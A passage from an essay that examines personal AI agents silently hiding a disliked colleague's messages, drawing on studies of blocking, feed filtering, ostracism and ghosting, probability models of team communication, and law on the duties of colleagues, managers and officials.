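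Warnings have a drawback too. Most participants admitted they would find a button that showed the original too tempting to resist, and one guessed she would press it about 80 percent of the time. A couple wanted the researchers to remove the button for that reason. If Ana's agent told her each time it hid one of Ben's messages, she might think about him more than if it had shown her the message. A short weekly list would probably tempt her less. However, participants were reacting to mock-ups and didn't use any of the designs in daily life.

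Jane Bailey, a law professor, made a related point in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. She said that muting someone who is attacking her on Twitter might relieve her pain at first, but "they are attacking me online and I don't know about that". She considered this a long-term problem because the harassment continues and people stop engaging with it.

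Ana's interests can suffer in the same way even though Ben isn't attacking her. Suppose he writes to the whole team, perhaps in good faith, that the budget is late because she never sent her figures. She did send them, and a one-line reply would clear it up. But her agent has hidden the message, so she says nothing, and the others may take her silence as an admission.

A survey of Ana's mood that week would show that the filter was working well. A fair test therefore has to measure both her mood and what happens to her at work.

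### A trial that could settle the question

Marshall proposed an experiment in which some people would stop checking an ex's Facebook page for a while and others would carry on as they liked. Personal agents would allow a better version, because they could hide the ex and record whether the hiding worked.

The trial would recruit people who resent someone they must keep dealing with, such as a colleague, a neighbour or a relative. It would leave out anyone in danger from that person, for whom hidden messages could be a serious risk. Everyone would use the same agent for ordinary tasks, and the researchers would assign them at random to one of four groups:

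- **No filter:** the agent hides nobody.
- **Silent filter:** the agent hides the person and keeps no list that the user can see.
- **Filter with a list:** the agent hides the same things but sends the user a short weekly summary of them.
- **Workbook:** the agent hides nobody, and the user completes the forgiveness exercises.

The filters would run for six months, during which participants would answer brief questions on their phones about their mood and how often they dwelled on the quarrel. To measure working relations, the researchers could record missed deadlines and unanswered questions, and ask colleagues who didn't know about the filter how well the two people worked together.

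The researchers would then switch the filters off and keep measuring for another six months. This stage matters most because the competing explanations predict similar results while a filter is running. If a filter gives people room to deal with a quarrel, those who used one should ruminate less than the group without a filter, even after the person reappears. If it only helps them avoid the quarrel, their rumination should return to that group's level or rise above it, and their working relations should be worse. Soon after the filters went off, each pair could complete a small joint task to test whether the user could still work with the person.

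Comparing the two filtered groups would show the effect of secrecy. If people who received the weekly list felt as calm as those who saw nothing, and missed less at work, there would be little reason to offer the silent version. If the list prolonged the quarrel, Ana's refusal to see one would look more sensible than it does now.

The smaller the effect the researchers want to detect, the more participants they need. With the usual standards, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect size. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, close to the workbook's effect on depression, would take about 392 people per group. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the trial would have to start with roughly 2,100 people across the four groups. Ho and colleagues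 recruited more than twice that number, so a trial of this size is feasible.

Participants would know whether their agent was hiding someone, so those who had hoped for a filter and didn't get one might feel worse out of disappointment. The researchers could reduce this by promising them the filter after the study, much as Ho and colleagues gave their second group the workbook later. Some people would look up the hidden person anyway, and the main analysis should still count them in their assigned groups.

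An ethics committee would probably insist that urgent messages get through in every group. That would make even the silent filter milder than Ana's, so a good result wouldn't show that hers was safe, although a bad result would be strong evidence that it wasn't. The researchers would also have to decide what to tell the hidden people, who would be part of the experiment too. If the hidden people knew about the filter, it would no longer be silent, and any change in how the pair got on might come from their being told.

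## Whether hiding individuals divides groups and publics

Hiding Ben could be good for Ana but bad for the people around her. If many people use agents this way, the effect depends on whom they hide and whether they tend to hide the same people.

### Whom people block when blocking is easy

The best experimental evidence concerns politics. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) describe two field experiments with accounts that looked human, identified as Democratic or Republican, and reposted news from outlets on that side. The researchers randomly assigned politically active Twitter users a follower from one party or the other and recorded which users blocked the accounts.

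In the first experiment, in December 2020, 2,010 users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. That ratio is imprecise because few users blocked anyone. The published figures imply that about 6 percent blocked an opponent and half a percent, or only about five people, blocked an ally. The second experiment, in spring 2022, probably gives a safer figure. Users were about four times as likely to block an opponent as a politically neutral account. They blocked allies and neutral accounts at similar rates, so they seem to have been shutting out opponents more than sparing allies.

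Democrats blocked opponents more than Republicans did. In 2020 they were 26 times as likely to block a Republican account as a Democratic one, while Republicans were about three times as likely to block a Democratic account as a Republican one. The gap was much smaller in 2022. Martel and colleagues think the gap came mostly from what the accounts posted, because the Republican ones had reposted material that was less reliable, more slanted and more toxic. When the researchers showed 606 Twitter users profiles without any posts, they found no clear difference between the parties. People were still about three times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account, so they seem to block accounts for both their posts and their party.

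In these surveys, 27 percent of the 96 blockers said they never wanted to see the account's posts, which was the most common reason for blocking. Only 5 percent mainly wanted to stop the account from seeing theirs. An agent that quietly hides people would give most of these users what they wanted. It would also be easier to use than Twitter's block, which took more steps than following someone back. But Martel and colleagues didn't test whether people block more when blocking is easier, or measure how blocking affected anyone's knowledge or opinions.

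All of these users were reacting to a stranger. Most blocks on Bluesky also involve strangers, but its records cover the whole platform. Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) examined 34 million accounts as they stood in April 2025 in *Open or Blocked Skies?* About 13 percent had blocked someone, and 28 percent had been blocked. The blocked accounts had written 90 percent of all posts.

Bluesky may be less fractured than that suggests. Half of the blocked accounts were blocked by only one person, and blocks, including those from shared lists, cut across very few existing connections. When Sokoto and colleagues removed every follow that a block had made useless, the total number of follows fell by just 0.82 percent. They conclude that people can shape their own surroundings by blocking without silencing others, but warn that blocking may reduce contact between communities and encourage echo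 chambers.

The warning is compatible with the small loss of follows, because a block can also prevent a connection that would otherwise have formed. Galbiati and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. Among pairs of accounts with no recent contact, 23 percent of those with a block were only two steps apart in the network, compared with 12 percent of similar pairs without one. So people often blocked strangers they were fairly likely to run into.

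Political accounts were also more likely to have been blocked. Among accounts with at least ten posts, about 76 percent of those that a classifier judged to be left- or right-leaning had been blocked by at least one user, compared with 63 percent of neutral ones. About 40 percent of the political accounts on each side appeared on a shared blocklist, but only 7 percent of left-leaning accounts and 9 percent of right-leaning accounts were on a list made by someone who shared their politics.

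People who post more also tend to be blocked more. *Self-Moderation in the Decentralized Era* (Bono, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 427,118 Bluesky users who posted mostly in English over three months in 2024. The number of blocks a user received correlated strongly with the user's activity (0.55) and more weakly with the toxicity of their posts (0.20). It had no clear connection with whether they shared unreliable news. If offices work the same way, agents would most often hide the people who write the most, some of whom write a lot because colleagues depend on them for information.

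### When one decision hides someone from thousands

Most Bluesky users received few blocks from individuals. Shared blocklists produce far more blocks, because each subscriber blocks everyone on the list, including anyone its owner adds later. Sokoto and colleagues counted 119 million individual blocks and 16 billion through lists. Only 79 people created the 100 most popular lists, which account for two-thirds of subscriptions.

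A mistake by one of those 79 people can therefore spread widely. Almost a third of the accounts on lists had never posted anything, and some of these were on lists meant to stop spam. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) draws on interviews with volunteer moderators who can block whole servers on behalf of their communities. It describes a moderator's dilemma over a badly run server that also hosted a huge number of ordinary users. Some moderators thought it safer to block too much than too little.

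An agent company could create the same pattern without publishing any lists. If its model tended to classify a certain style of email as hostile, agents in many offices could hide the people who write that way, and each user might think the decision was a private one.

Even very heavy blocking doesn't seem to silence people on Bluesky. Sokoto and colleagues estimate that heavily blocked users posted more and gained more followers over the following four weeks. They suggest that some of these users were pushing back and that their supporters rallied behind them. Alternatively, controversial posts may attract both blocks and followers, an effect the researchers' adjustments may not fully remove. Ben, however, has no large group of supporters outside the team who could make up for eleven colleagues ignoring him.

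### Whether seeing less changes how people feel

People who block their opponents presumably disliked them already. Blocking would do further damage if no longer seeing opponents made that dislike worse, and experiments on social media feeds have had mixed results on whether it does.

A 2023 Facebook study tested a version of this worry by changing how much people saw from like-minded sources around the 2020 US election. It found no evidence of an effect on polarization, according to *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). One attempt to show people more from the other side had made participants less polarized, while another had made them more polarized.

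Piccardi and colleagues suspected that the tone of political posts mattered more than which side they came from. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as distrust, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile, and they made up about 11 percent of what participants saw before the extension changed their feeds.

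After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. A week later, everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Participants who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points cooler. The researchers compare each difference to about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings towards the opposing party.

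The effect is real but modest, and the first estimate is compatible with anything from 0.2 to 4.1 points. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters said the extension made no difference to their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". So a filter can change how someone feels about a whole group without their realising it.

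*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* is a closer comparison for an agent that hides people, because it tested removing whole accounts. In two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, researchers gave Twitter users an incentive to unfollow influencers who posted extreme partisan material. Feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5 percent compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months.

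These two results are the best evidence that shutting people out doesn't always divide the public. Someone who hears less from the angriest people in politics may view ordinary opponents more favourably. If Ben constantly told Ana that everyone on the other side of the building's parking dispute was a crook, she might get on better with those neighbours after hiding him.

But in both experiments, the researchers chose what to remove because it was divisive. The users Martel and colleagues studied blocked opponents partly for being opponents, and a filter that did the same would also remove reasonable opponents. A user might then learn about the other party only from what its critics chose to repeat. Ben's messages are civil, so neither experiment gives much reason to think that hiding him would make Ana feel warmer towards anyone.

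### Two trials among neighbours

Nextdoor is much more like a residents' committee than politics on X is, since its members join with their real names and home addresses and deal only with people who live nearby. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 members. In both, Nextdoor hid offensive material from half the members and left everything visible to the rest.

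In the first trial, in the United States in 2022, the filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then many people had already read it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12 percent. None of the eleven other measures the researchers tracked changed significantly. These included how often members visited, how much they read and posted, and how much of what they posted was offensive.

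Members of the filtered group could switch to seeing all comments, but they did so less than 1 percent of the times the switch appeared. The disabled social media users in the earlier interviews had expected such a switch to be very hard to resist. But they were imagining abuse aimed at them, while most Nextdoor members were probably missing an argument between other people. Ana's temptation to look would be somewhere between the two.

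The second trial began in November 2023 and included members in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. This time Google's Perspective software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as people wrote them. If a post or comment scored at least 0.70 out of 1, the filter kept it off the newsfeed. The filter also suppressed notifications about offensive posts. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent, and views of offensive comments by about 70 percent.

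Over the next 60 days, Grüning and Katsaros again found almost no change in what members did. Those with the filter visited, read and posted about as much as the control group, and posted offensive material about as often. Only one of thirteen further measures changed. The average toxicity of the comments members read fell by 4.8 percent in the filtered group and 2.6 percent in the control group. That difference is small and is to be expected from a filter that removes toxic comments.

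The researchers argue that because the second trial's filter was much stronger, the first trial's result can't be explained by its filter removing too little. This is only partly convincing, because offensive posts made up only roughly one in 1,700 of the posts that members of the control group viewed. Removing nearly all of them may have no visible effect even if seeing them matters. In the earlier invented example, Ben accounted for one in 40 of the items Ana received, so hiding him would change her day much more.

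The trials are still useful evidence that filtering doesn't inevitably make people withdraw. They were large enough to detect very small differences, and members used a real service as they normally would, reading posts by people who lived near them. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

The trials apply only partly to Ana. Both filters removed content, not people, so if a neighbour wrote one offensive post about parking, members could still see that neighbour's offer to lend someone a ladder. Neither trial surveyed members about their wellbeing or trust in their neighbours, and trust could fall without anyone posting less. Nextdoor also assigned the filter to individual members, so the trials can't show what happens when everyone on a street uses one.

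Silent filtering may also do little to improve a group's behaviour. Grüning and Katsaros discuss an earlier Facebook study in which people wrote fewer offensive comments after the platform removed one of theirs, but not after it hid one. Facebook told people about removals, so they had a chance to learn from them. If Ben annoys his colleagues by copying the whole team into every minor question, one irritated reply might stop him, but he would carry on if eleven colleagues silently filtered out his emails.

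### A team of twelve

None of these studies follows a small group whose members hide each other, but a simple calculation can at least show what kinds of damage to expect.

Suppose every member of Ana's team has an agent, and each agent hides one colleague, picked at random from the other eleven. Someone then writes to the whole team to say that a deadline has moved. Each of the eleven recipients has a 10 in 11 chance of seeing the message, so the probability that all of them see it is:

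(10/11)¹¹ ≈ 0.35

About two-thirds of messages to the whole team would miss at least one person, even though each agent hides only one colleague. A larger team wouldn't do much better. If everyone hides one person at random, the probability that a message reaches the whole team approaches 37 percent as the team grows.

Suppose instead that the other eleven agents all hide Ben, while Ben's agent hides nobody. Everyone gets every message sent to the team except Ben's, which nobody gets.

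The table compares these two cases with one in which only Ana hides Ben. A "hidden link" means one person's messages don't reach one particular colleague. Twelve people have 132 possible links, since each can write to eleven others. The table assumes everyone sends the same number of messages to the whole team.

| Who hides whom | Hidden links | Team-wide messages that reach everyone | Colleagues who see a message from Ben |
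|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana hides Ben | 1 | 92% | 10 of 11 |
| Each agent hides one colleague at random | 12 | 35% | 10 of 11, on average |
| All eleven colleagues hide Ben | 11 | 92% | None |

Random hiding mainly harms coordination. More than 90 percent of individual deliveries still succeed, but a team often needs everyone to know the same thing, and one person working to the old deadline can hold up the other eleven. The sender can't fix this by phoning whoever missed the message, because the removal is silent and the sender doesn't know who that was. After a discussion in which all twelve people spoke, every member would have missed somebody, and most would have missed different people.

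Yet everyone can still be heard. If a team member spots a serious mistake in the budget and writes to everyone, about ten colleagues will read the warning. One of them will probably mention it, in person or by email, to anyone whose agent hid it.

When everyone on a team of twelve hides Ben, the other eleven still coordinate well, and some may feel that the team runs more smoothly than ever. The loss falls almost entirely on Ben, whose messages nobody reads. His colleagues lose only what he alone could have told them. But if he is the one who spots a mistake in the budget, they can't learn about it from each other over lunch, because none of them has seen his warning.

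A manager could easily overlook this. Team-wide messages reach everyone 92 percent of the time whether only Ana hides Ben or all his colleagues do, so a manager can't use that figure to tell a private quarrel from the complete exclusion of one person. Counting hidden links doesn't help either, because random hiding produces slightly more of them than hiding Ben does.

The worry about publics is that people will hide those on the other side. Suppose the team has split into two camps of six over a reorganisation, and each agent hides one random member of the opposing camp. A message to the whole team then reaches everyone with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33 percent, which is almost the same as with random hiding. But everyone who misses a message belongs to the camp opposing the sender, so each side hears all of its own arguments and only some of its opponents'. This is closer to what Sunstein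 fears, and Martel and colleagues' results suggest that people do tend to target the other side when they block strangers over politics.

In a country, few messages need to reach everyone, and most opinions have many speakers. Hiding people along party lines could still do harm, since it removes many speakers with similar views at once. So the main risk for a small team is probably that it loses information or shuts out a member, while for a public it is that the two sides stop hearing each other.

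The calculation leaves out that people talk in corridors, notice when a colleague seems badly informed, and don't choose whom to hide at random. Many would hide nobody. If each agent had only a one in four chance of hiding a random colleague, a message would reach the whole team about 78 percent of the time.

### What agent companies' data could show

The evidence only partly supports the fear of fragmentation. People block along party lines, and shared lists can turn one person's judgement into thousands of exclusions. But no study described here shows that blocking opponents makes people more hostile to them, and people became friendlier in the experiments that removed hostile posts and extreme influencers. There is hardly any evidence either way for teams and committees. The Nextdoor results are mildly reassuring about hiding offensive posts, but they don't show what happens when a group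 hides one of its members.

Companies that run agents could fill much of this gap without reading anyone's messages. Most usefully, they could measure how often several people in the same team hide the same colleague. Some overlap would happen by chance. If every agent in a team of twelve hid one random colleague, an average of 0.85 members would be hidden by three or more colleagues. The companies could calculate the overlap expected by chance for the actual amount of hiding. If actual overlap were much higher, people or their agents would be converging on the same targets, and the main danger would be exclusion. If it were close to chance, missed deadlines would be the greater concern for managers.

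Eleven colleagues might independently dislike someone who is rude to all of them, so overlap alone wouldn't show that they were copying each other. Timing would help to show this. If Ana hid Ben in March and four teammates hid him in April, the companies could check whether anything else had happened, such as an argument in a meeting. They could also separate the people users had named from those the agents had inferred that users disliked. If a cluster consisted mostly of inferred exclusions, that would suggest that the software was the cause.

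To judge whether hiding individuals divides publics, researchers would need to know whether users mostly hide people from the other side, and how much they still hear from that side afterwards. A user who hides three furious commentators from the other side but keeps reading twenty calmer ones still hears far more opposing views than a user who hides everyone who disagrees.

Such data would be sensitive. Even on Bluesky, where anyone can look up a block, Galbiati and colleagues withheld their raw records because, in bulk, the records reveal relationships between identifiable people. In a team of twelve, reporting that nine agents hide the same person might be enough to identify Ben. Companies would have to publish totals across thousands of teams, and probably let independent researchers check the calculations. Bono and colleagues call on other social media platforms to share their blocking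 data too.

These records would still show only who hides whom. To find out what hiding does to a group, researchers would have to assign it to whole teams, which neither Nextdoor trial did. They could let everyone in randomly chosen teams hide colleagues, and switch the feature off in the other teams. After each meeting, they could ask each member separately what the team had decided, who had objected and what was due next. If hiding harms coordination, members' answers should agree less often in teams with the feature. The researchers could also ask how much members trust each other, and test whether a warning given to only one member reaches the rest, which it wouldn't if they had all hidden that person.

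## What removal does to the excluded person and what that person is owed

A team can run smoothly while eleven of its members hide the twelfth, so a smoothly running team is poor evidence that Ben is all right. Psychologists have studied ostracism for decades, but nearly always in people who could tell that others were ignoring them. Ana wants to keep Ben from finding out, but if he does, that research describes roughly what he can expect. Even if he never finds out, he may lose a good deal without feeling anything.

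### Ostracism in the laboratory

The standard experiment uses Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game from 2000. The participant believes the other players are people, but a program controls them. In one version, everyone gets the ball equally often. In the other, the participant gets it twice and then only watches the others throw it to each other. In most studies, researchers then ask participants how they feel, and in particular whether they feel that they belong, have some control and matter, and whether they think well of themselves.

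*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 of these experiments, with 11,869 participants. Ostracised players scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included players on the first measure after the game, and 0.73 worse on the last measure, taken about five minutes after the game on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ostracised player did worse than about 91 percent of included players on the first measure and about 77 percent on the last.

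These are very large effects for a few minutes of a dull game with strangers. They held for men and women and across ages and countries, but their size varied a lot between experiments. By the researchers' figures, the first effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anything from zero to more than twice the average. Five minutes is also too short to show how long the hurt lasts. Kipling Williams, one of the researchers, has proposed that months or years of ostracism lead to helplessness and depression, but nobody could ethically test that in a laboratory.

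Cyberball differs from Ana's filter in two ways. A player can see the ball go to everyone else, but Ben can't see that Ana reads other people's emails and not his. And in every experiment that Hartgerink and colleagues included, all the other players excluded the participant, whereas Ana is only one of Ben's eleven colleagues. The game is a better model of what would happen if the whole team hid Ben and he noticed.

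### Being ignored at work

Workplace studies cover longer periods and people who know each other. *Consequences of Workplace Ostracism* (Li, Xu and Kwan, 2021) combined 95 samples totalling 26,767 people. Those who felt more ostracised were more emotionally exhausted (a correlation of 0.43), less satisfied with their jobs (−0.38) and more inclined to quit (0.30). Differences in ostracism are associated with about 18 percent of the variation in exhaustion.

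Exhausted people may also be quicker to feel ignored, so the correlations don't show how much of this is caused by ostracism. In every sample, people answered a questionnaire about how much they thought others at work ignored or excluded them. If Ana's agent worked perfectly, her part in excluding Ben wouldn't affect his answers.

Quietly ignoring Ben may harm him more than being rude to him, though Ana may assume it is kinder. *Is Negative Attention Better Than No Attention?* compares ostracism with harassment at work in three studies. In the first, employees considered ostracism more socially acceptable than harassment, less harmful and less likely to break their employer's rules. In the other two, however, ostracism had the stronger association with low wellbeing and a weak sense of belonging. Ostracism also predicted who had left a large organisation three years later, while harassment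 didn't. Companies may deal with open harassment more readily, which could explain part of the difference.

Unanswered email is the form of ostracism closest to Ben's. In *Put You Down versus Tune You Out*, Yuan, Park and Sliter (2020) separate active rudeness, such as sarcasm or shouting in capitals, from passive rudeness, such as ignoring a request or replying without answering the question. They analysed 75 rude email incidents, each described by a university employee soon after it happened. Employees found active rudeness more emotionally charged and passive rudeness more ambiguous. In a separate diary study, people who experienced more passive rudeness slept worse and began the next working day in a worse mood.

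Yuan and colleagues recount how the columnist Lucy Kellaway sent a colleague a carefully written email, waited all day and got a one-word reply, "Noted." Ana's agent could send Ben that reply within a second. He might be less hurt than if he heard nothing, but he still wouldn't have an answer.

A later experiment, *Resilience to ghosting?* (Langlais, Pons and colleagues, 2026), found no effect on sleep. The researchers told 112 single students that they were joining a dating pool. Some then spent about two hours texting a research assistant posing as a match, who either stopped replying without warning or politely ended the conversation. The rest received no texts. Sleep-tracking rings and sleep diaries showed no difference between the groups that night. The trial was big enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one, and losing a stranger after two hours is a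 minor loss. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every unanswered message does harm.

When people do feel ostracised, their colleagues can suffer too. *Italian validation of the workplace ostracism scale (WOS)* summarises an earlier analysis of 93 studies, in which ostracised employees helped others less and were more likely to withhold what they knew. If Ben realised that Ana was ignoring his emails, he might stop sending useful information to anyone.

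### A clear refusal or a silence

Whether silent removal hurts Ben less than an open refusal depends first on whether he notices it. According to *The Impact of Cyber-Ostracism on Bystanders’ Helping Behavior Among Undergraduates*, people recognise online exclusion by missing responses, such as messages read but not answered, posts without likes or comments, and silence in group chats. Ana's agent could hide some of these signs by answering politely, but it would have more trouble hiding that she never mentions anything he wrote.

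*The phantom pain of ghosting* (Telari, Pancani and Riva, 2025) provides the best comparison of what happens once people do notice. In its larger experiment, 90 people chatted online for 15 minutes a day over nine days with a partner who worked for the researchers. On the fourth day, some partners said they wanted to stop, some disappeared without explanation, and some carried on.

On the fourth day, openly rejected participants felt more excluded and, surprisingly, more confused than ghosted ones. Both feelings then faded quickly among rejected participants. Ghosted participants' confusion fell only slightly, and their feelings of exclusion did not decline steadily. Their ratings of their partner's morality also fell about four times as steeply over the remaining days as rejected participants' ratings did.

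Each group had only about 30 people, and they lost someone they had known for three days. Rejection or silence from a former friend might hurt much more. The results do fit what other researchers have suggested. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* predicts that an explicit refusal will hurt least because the person refusing at least responds. *Psychologists simulate ghosting—and reveal why it’s so damaging* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which ghosting hurt about as much as rejection but left people still seeking contact.

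The evidence is mixed. In *Assessing the relationship between early maladaptive schemas and interpersonal problems*, which used written scenarios, people expressed negative feelings an estimated 18 percent of the time after an ambiguous rejection and 8 percent after an explicit one, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

Some people stay silent out of kindness. *Ghosting* (2024) reports experiments in which people who ghosted someone cared more about that person's wellbeing than the person realised. *Antecedents and consequences of silent treatment in close adult relationships* explains that other people use silence to punish or to set a boundary. Ben would have to guess which of these Ana meant.

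Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented numbers, that an open refusal causes Ben one unit of hurt, and discovering that Ana has secretly hidden him causes one and a half. Secrecy then causes less hurt on average only if his chance of discovering it is below two in three. If he has a 5 percent chance of finding out each week, his total chance passes that level after about five months. Ana could reasonably hope to hide a stranger for ever, but she shares an office and a building with Ben, and he could find out as soon as a colleague asks him why she never answers.

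### Harms that Ben may never feel

Even perfect secrecy would protect only Ben's feelings. In his essay *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. Nagel finds it hard to believe that this is a misfortune for the man only once he finds out, since discovering the betrayal makes him unhappy because the betrayal was already bad. Even if Nagel is wrong, the filter can damage Ben's practical interests without his knowing why.

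A false assurance can do more damage than no reply, although it hurts the excluded person less at the time. Suppose Ben notices that the team's budget counts one grant twice and emails Ana, who keeps the figures. If she had told him she wouldn't read his emails, he would have written to someone else. But if her agent hides his email and replies "Thanks, I'll look into it", he can reasonably think he has done his part. When the mistake comes out, the team may blame him for not speaking up, and Ana will honestly say she never heard from him.

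Ben can also lose his say in decisions. Ana has told her agent to propose meetings at times he can't make. If one of those meetings divides up next year's projects, he gets whatever the others leave. He could also lose credit if the agent cuts his remarks from the meeting notes, especially if Ana forwards the notes to a manager at appraisal time. Ben would probably blame bad luck, since no single meeting would prove that he was being excluded.

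Ben also cannot answer an accusation if his reply goes to a folder Ana never opens. Their quarrel might have begun when a neighbour told her, wrongly, that Ben had complained about her to the landlord. Ben could show her the letter to prove that someone else had complained, but her agent would hide his explanation along with his other messages. Ana would then go on believing the mistake that led her to set up the filter.

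If the agent confuses him with the Ben in finance, the second Ben is in an even worse position, because Ana has no quarrel with him and didn't choose to hide him. He has nothing to apologise for and no reason to suspect her software, so he may send three reminders about an expense claim and conclude that she is careless or rude.

### Lists without appeal

Shared blocklists have caused similar problems for years. People on Twitter wanted them because they were being harassed by too many accounts to block one by one. Geiger (2016), in *Bot-based collective blocklists in Twitter*, describes software that let them maintain a list together. Geiger considers these lists a way for "counterpublics", groups that build their own spaces for discussion outside the dominant public, to moderate what they experience on a platform.

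Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues, in *Online Harassment and Content Moderation* (2018), interviewed people who used Twitter blocklists and people on them. The users still lacked adequate protection from harassment, and many of the blocked people thought that blocking them was unnecessary and unfair. The two groups didn't always agree on what counted as harassment. A shared list can therefore protect its users too little and still exclude people who don't deserve it.

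More recent figures come from Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. Its moderators can block an entire server, including members who have done nothing wrong. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users and found that 364 (20.1 percent) published their blocklists. Of those, 169 gave reasons, which is about 9 percent of all the servers examined, although some of the others may have had nothing to publish. The largest servers published their lists most often, at 45.3 percent, compared with 13.9 percent of the smallest.

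Where moderators did give reasons, spam was the most common, followed by harassment and automated accounts. Most people would probably accept all three, but someone who doesn't know the reason can't show that it is mistaken, and may not know whom to ask. Some widely shared lists draw on other lists whose owners they don't name. One list, Seirdy Tier-0, includes a server if at least 15 of 27 source lists block it, but its curator keeps the sources private. Other tools automatically copy trusted lists onto a server. One moderator worried that people would use such systems to gang up on accounts they simply disliked, as already happens with mass reporting on other platforms.

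Requiring several lists to agree protects people only if the lists are compiled independently. The same would apply to agents that pooled their users' exclusions. Suppose each of Ben's eleven colleagues has an agent with a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that its user wants to avoid him. If an agent may hide him only when at least three have independently reached that conclusion, the chance of a wrongful exclusion is about 1.5 percent. If every agent instead copies the first exclusion it learns of, one mistake hides him from the whole team, and the chance of at least one mistake is 43 percent.

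A shared exclusion could be harder to undo than to start. If Ana made up with Ben and deleted her instruction, ten other agents might keep hiding him because hers once did. He couldn't appeal to their developer as a customer unless he used the same product. He couldn't ask his colleagues to reconsider, because none of them would have decided to hide him. No company is known to pool exclusions like this, but the Mastodon tools show that copying them is technically easy.

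### Duties that come with a role

A private person owes a stranger very little attention. If a stranger emails Ana about double glazing, she can ignore him for ever without a reason. People in certain roles owe more, because others depend on them for something they can't easily get elsewhere.

| The user's role | What the excluded person depends on | What the user can usually hide |
|---|---|---|
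| Colleague | Answers about shared work and a part in shared decisions | Social posts, lunch invitations and small talk |
| Manager | Instructions, fair appraisal and a way to complain | Anything on personal accounts |
| Teacher | Teaching, marks and help if another pupil is a threat | Pupils' and parents' posts about other things |
| Doctor | Treatment, or a safe transfer to another doctor | Insults, once someone has checked them for symptoms |
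| Landlord | Repairs and answers to formal notices | Remarks that don't concern the tenancy |
| Public official | Services, decisions and a way to challenge them | Posts on accounts that are truly private |

These duties guarantee access to a service more than access to a particular person. A landlord who can't bear a tenant can hire a managing agent, and a manager can ask a colleague to handle someone's complaints. Filtering is much easier to defend when someone else reliably deals with whatever the filter catches. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, similarly allows them to end their relationship with a patient in some circumstances, but expects them to tell the patient why and to arrange for the patient's care to continue.

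Managers need to take particular care. *Italian validation of the workplace ostracism scale (WOS)* summarises an analysis of 93 studies in which leaders' behaviour was the strongest predictor of whether employees felt ostracised. If Ana became Ben's manager, she would have to drop most of her instruction or let someone else manage him.

*Lindke v. Freed*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2024, is the best-known recent American case on public officials who block people on social media. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted about both his family and his job on one Facebook page. When a resident, Kevin Lindke, criticised the city's response to the pandemic in the comments, Freed deleted what he wrote and eventually blocked him. The justices held unanimously that an official acts for the government on social media only if the official had actual authority to speak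 for it and claimed to be using that authority in the relevant posts. Otherwise the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, doesn't apply. The justices sent the case back to a lower court to apply this test.

*Lindke* concerns whether a citizen can take part in a discussion on an official's page, and it doesn't oblige the official to read what the citizen writes. The Supreme Court had already held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the First Amendment doesn't require policymakers to listen. In 2018, a federal judge in New York ruled that Donald Trump couldn't block critics on Twitter but suggested that he could mute them, because muted users can still reply. That case ended without a binding precedent after Trump left office. An American official who has an agent silently hide a critic may therefore be on safer constitutional ground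 than one who blocks the critic openly, even though the hidden critic is more likely to waste time writing to someone who isn't reading.

Other laws do require officials to respond. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 generally gives public authorities 20 working days to answer a written request for information. An authority can refuse a vexatious request, but it normally has to tell the person so. An official whose agent hid the request would miss the deadline without having decided whether to answer it.

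Employment law gives Ben limited protection. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or to retaliate against workers who complain about such discrimination. It doesn't cover ordinary grudges. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a supervisor's failure to invite an employee to lunch is usually trivial. But excluding the employee from a weekly training lunch that matters for promotion could be unlawful retaliation if it would discourage a reasonable worker from complaining. By that reasoning, a manager's filter could be lawful when it hides Ben's holiday photos but unlawful when it keeps him out of meetings because he reported discrimination.

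In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers more characteristics, including age and disability, and can make an employer liable for what one employee does to another at work. An employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the conduct. Again, Ana's resentment alone wouldn't be enough for a claim under the Act. But if an agent used the tone of people's emails to decide whom to hide, and kept choosing colleagues who had learned English late in life, the employer could face a discrimination claim even if no employee intended the pattern.

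### When a hidden message still counts

Ana might suppose that a notice she never saw can't bind her. In many situations the law puts that risk on her.

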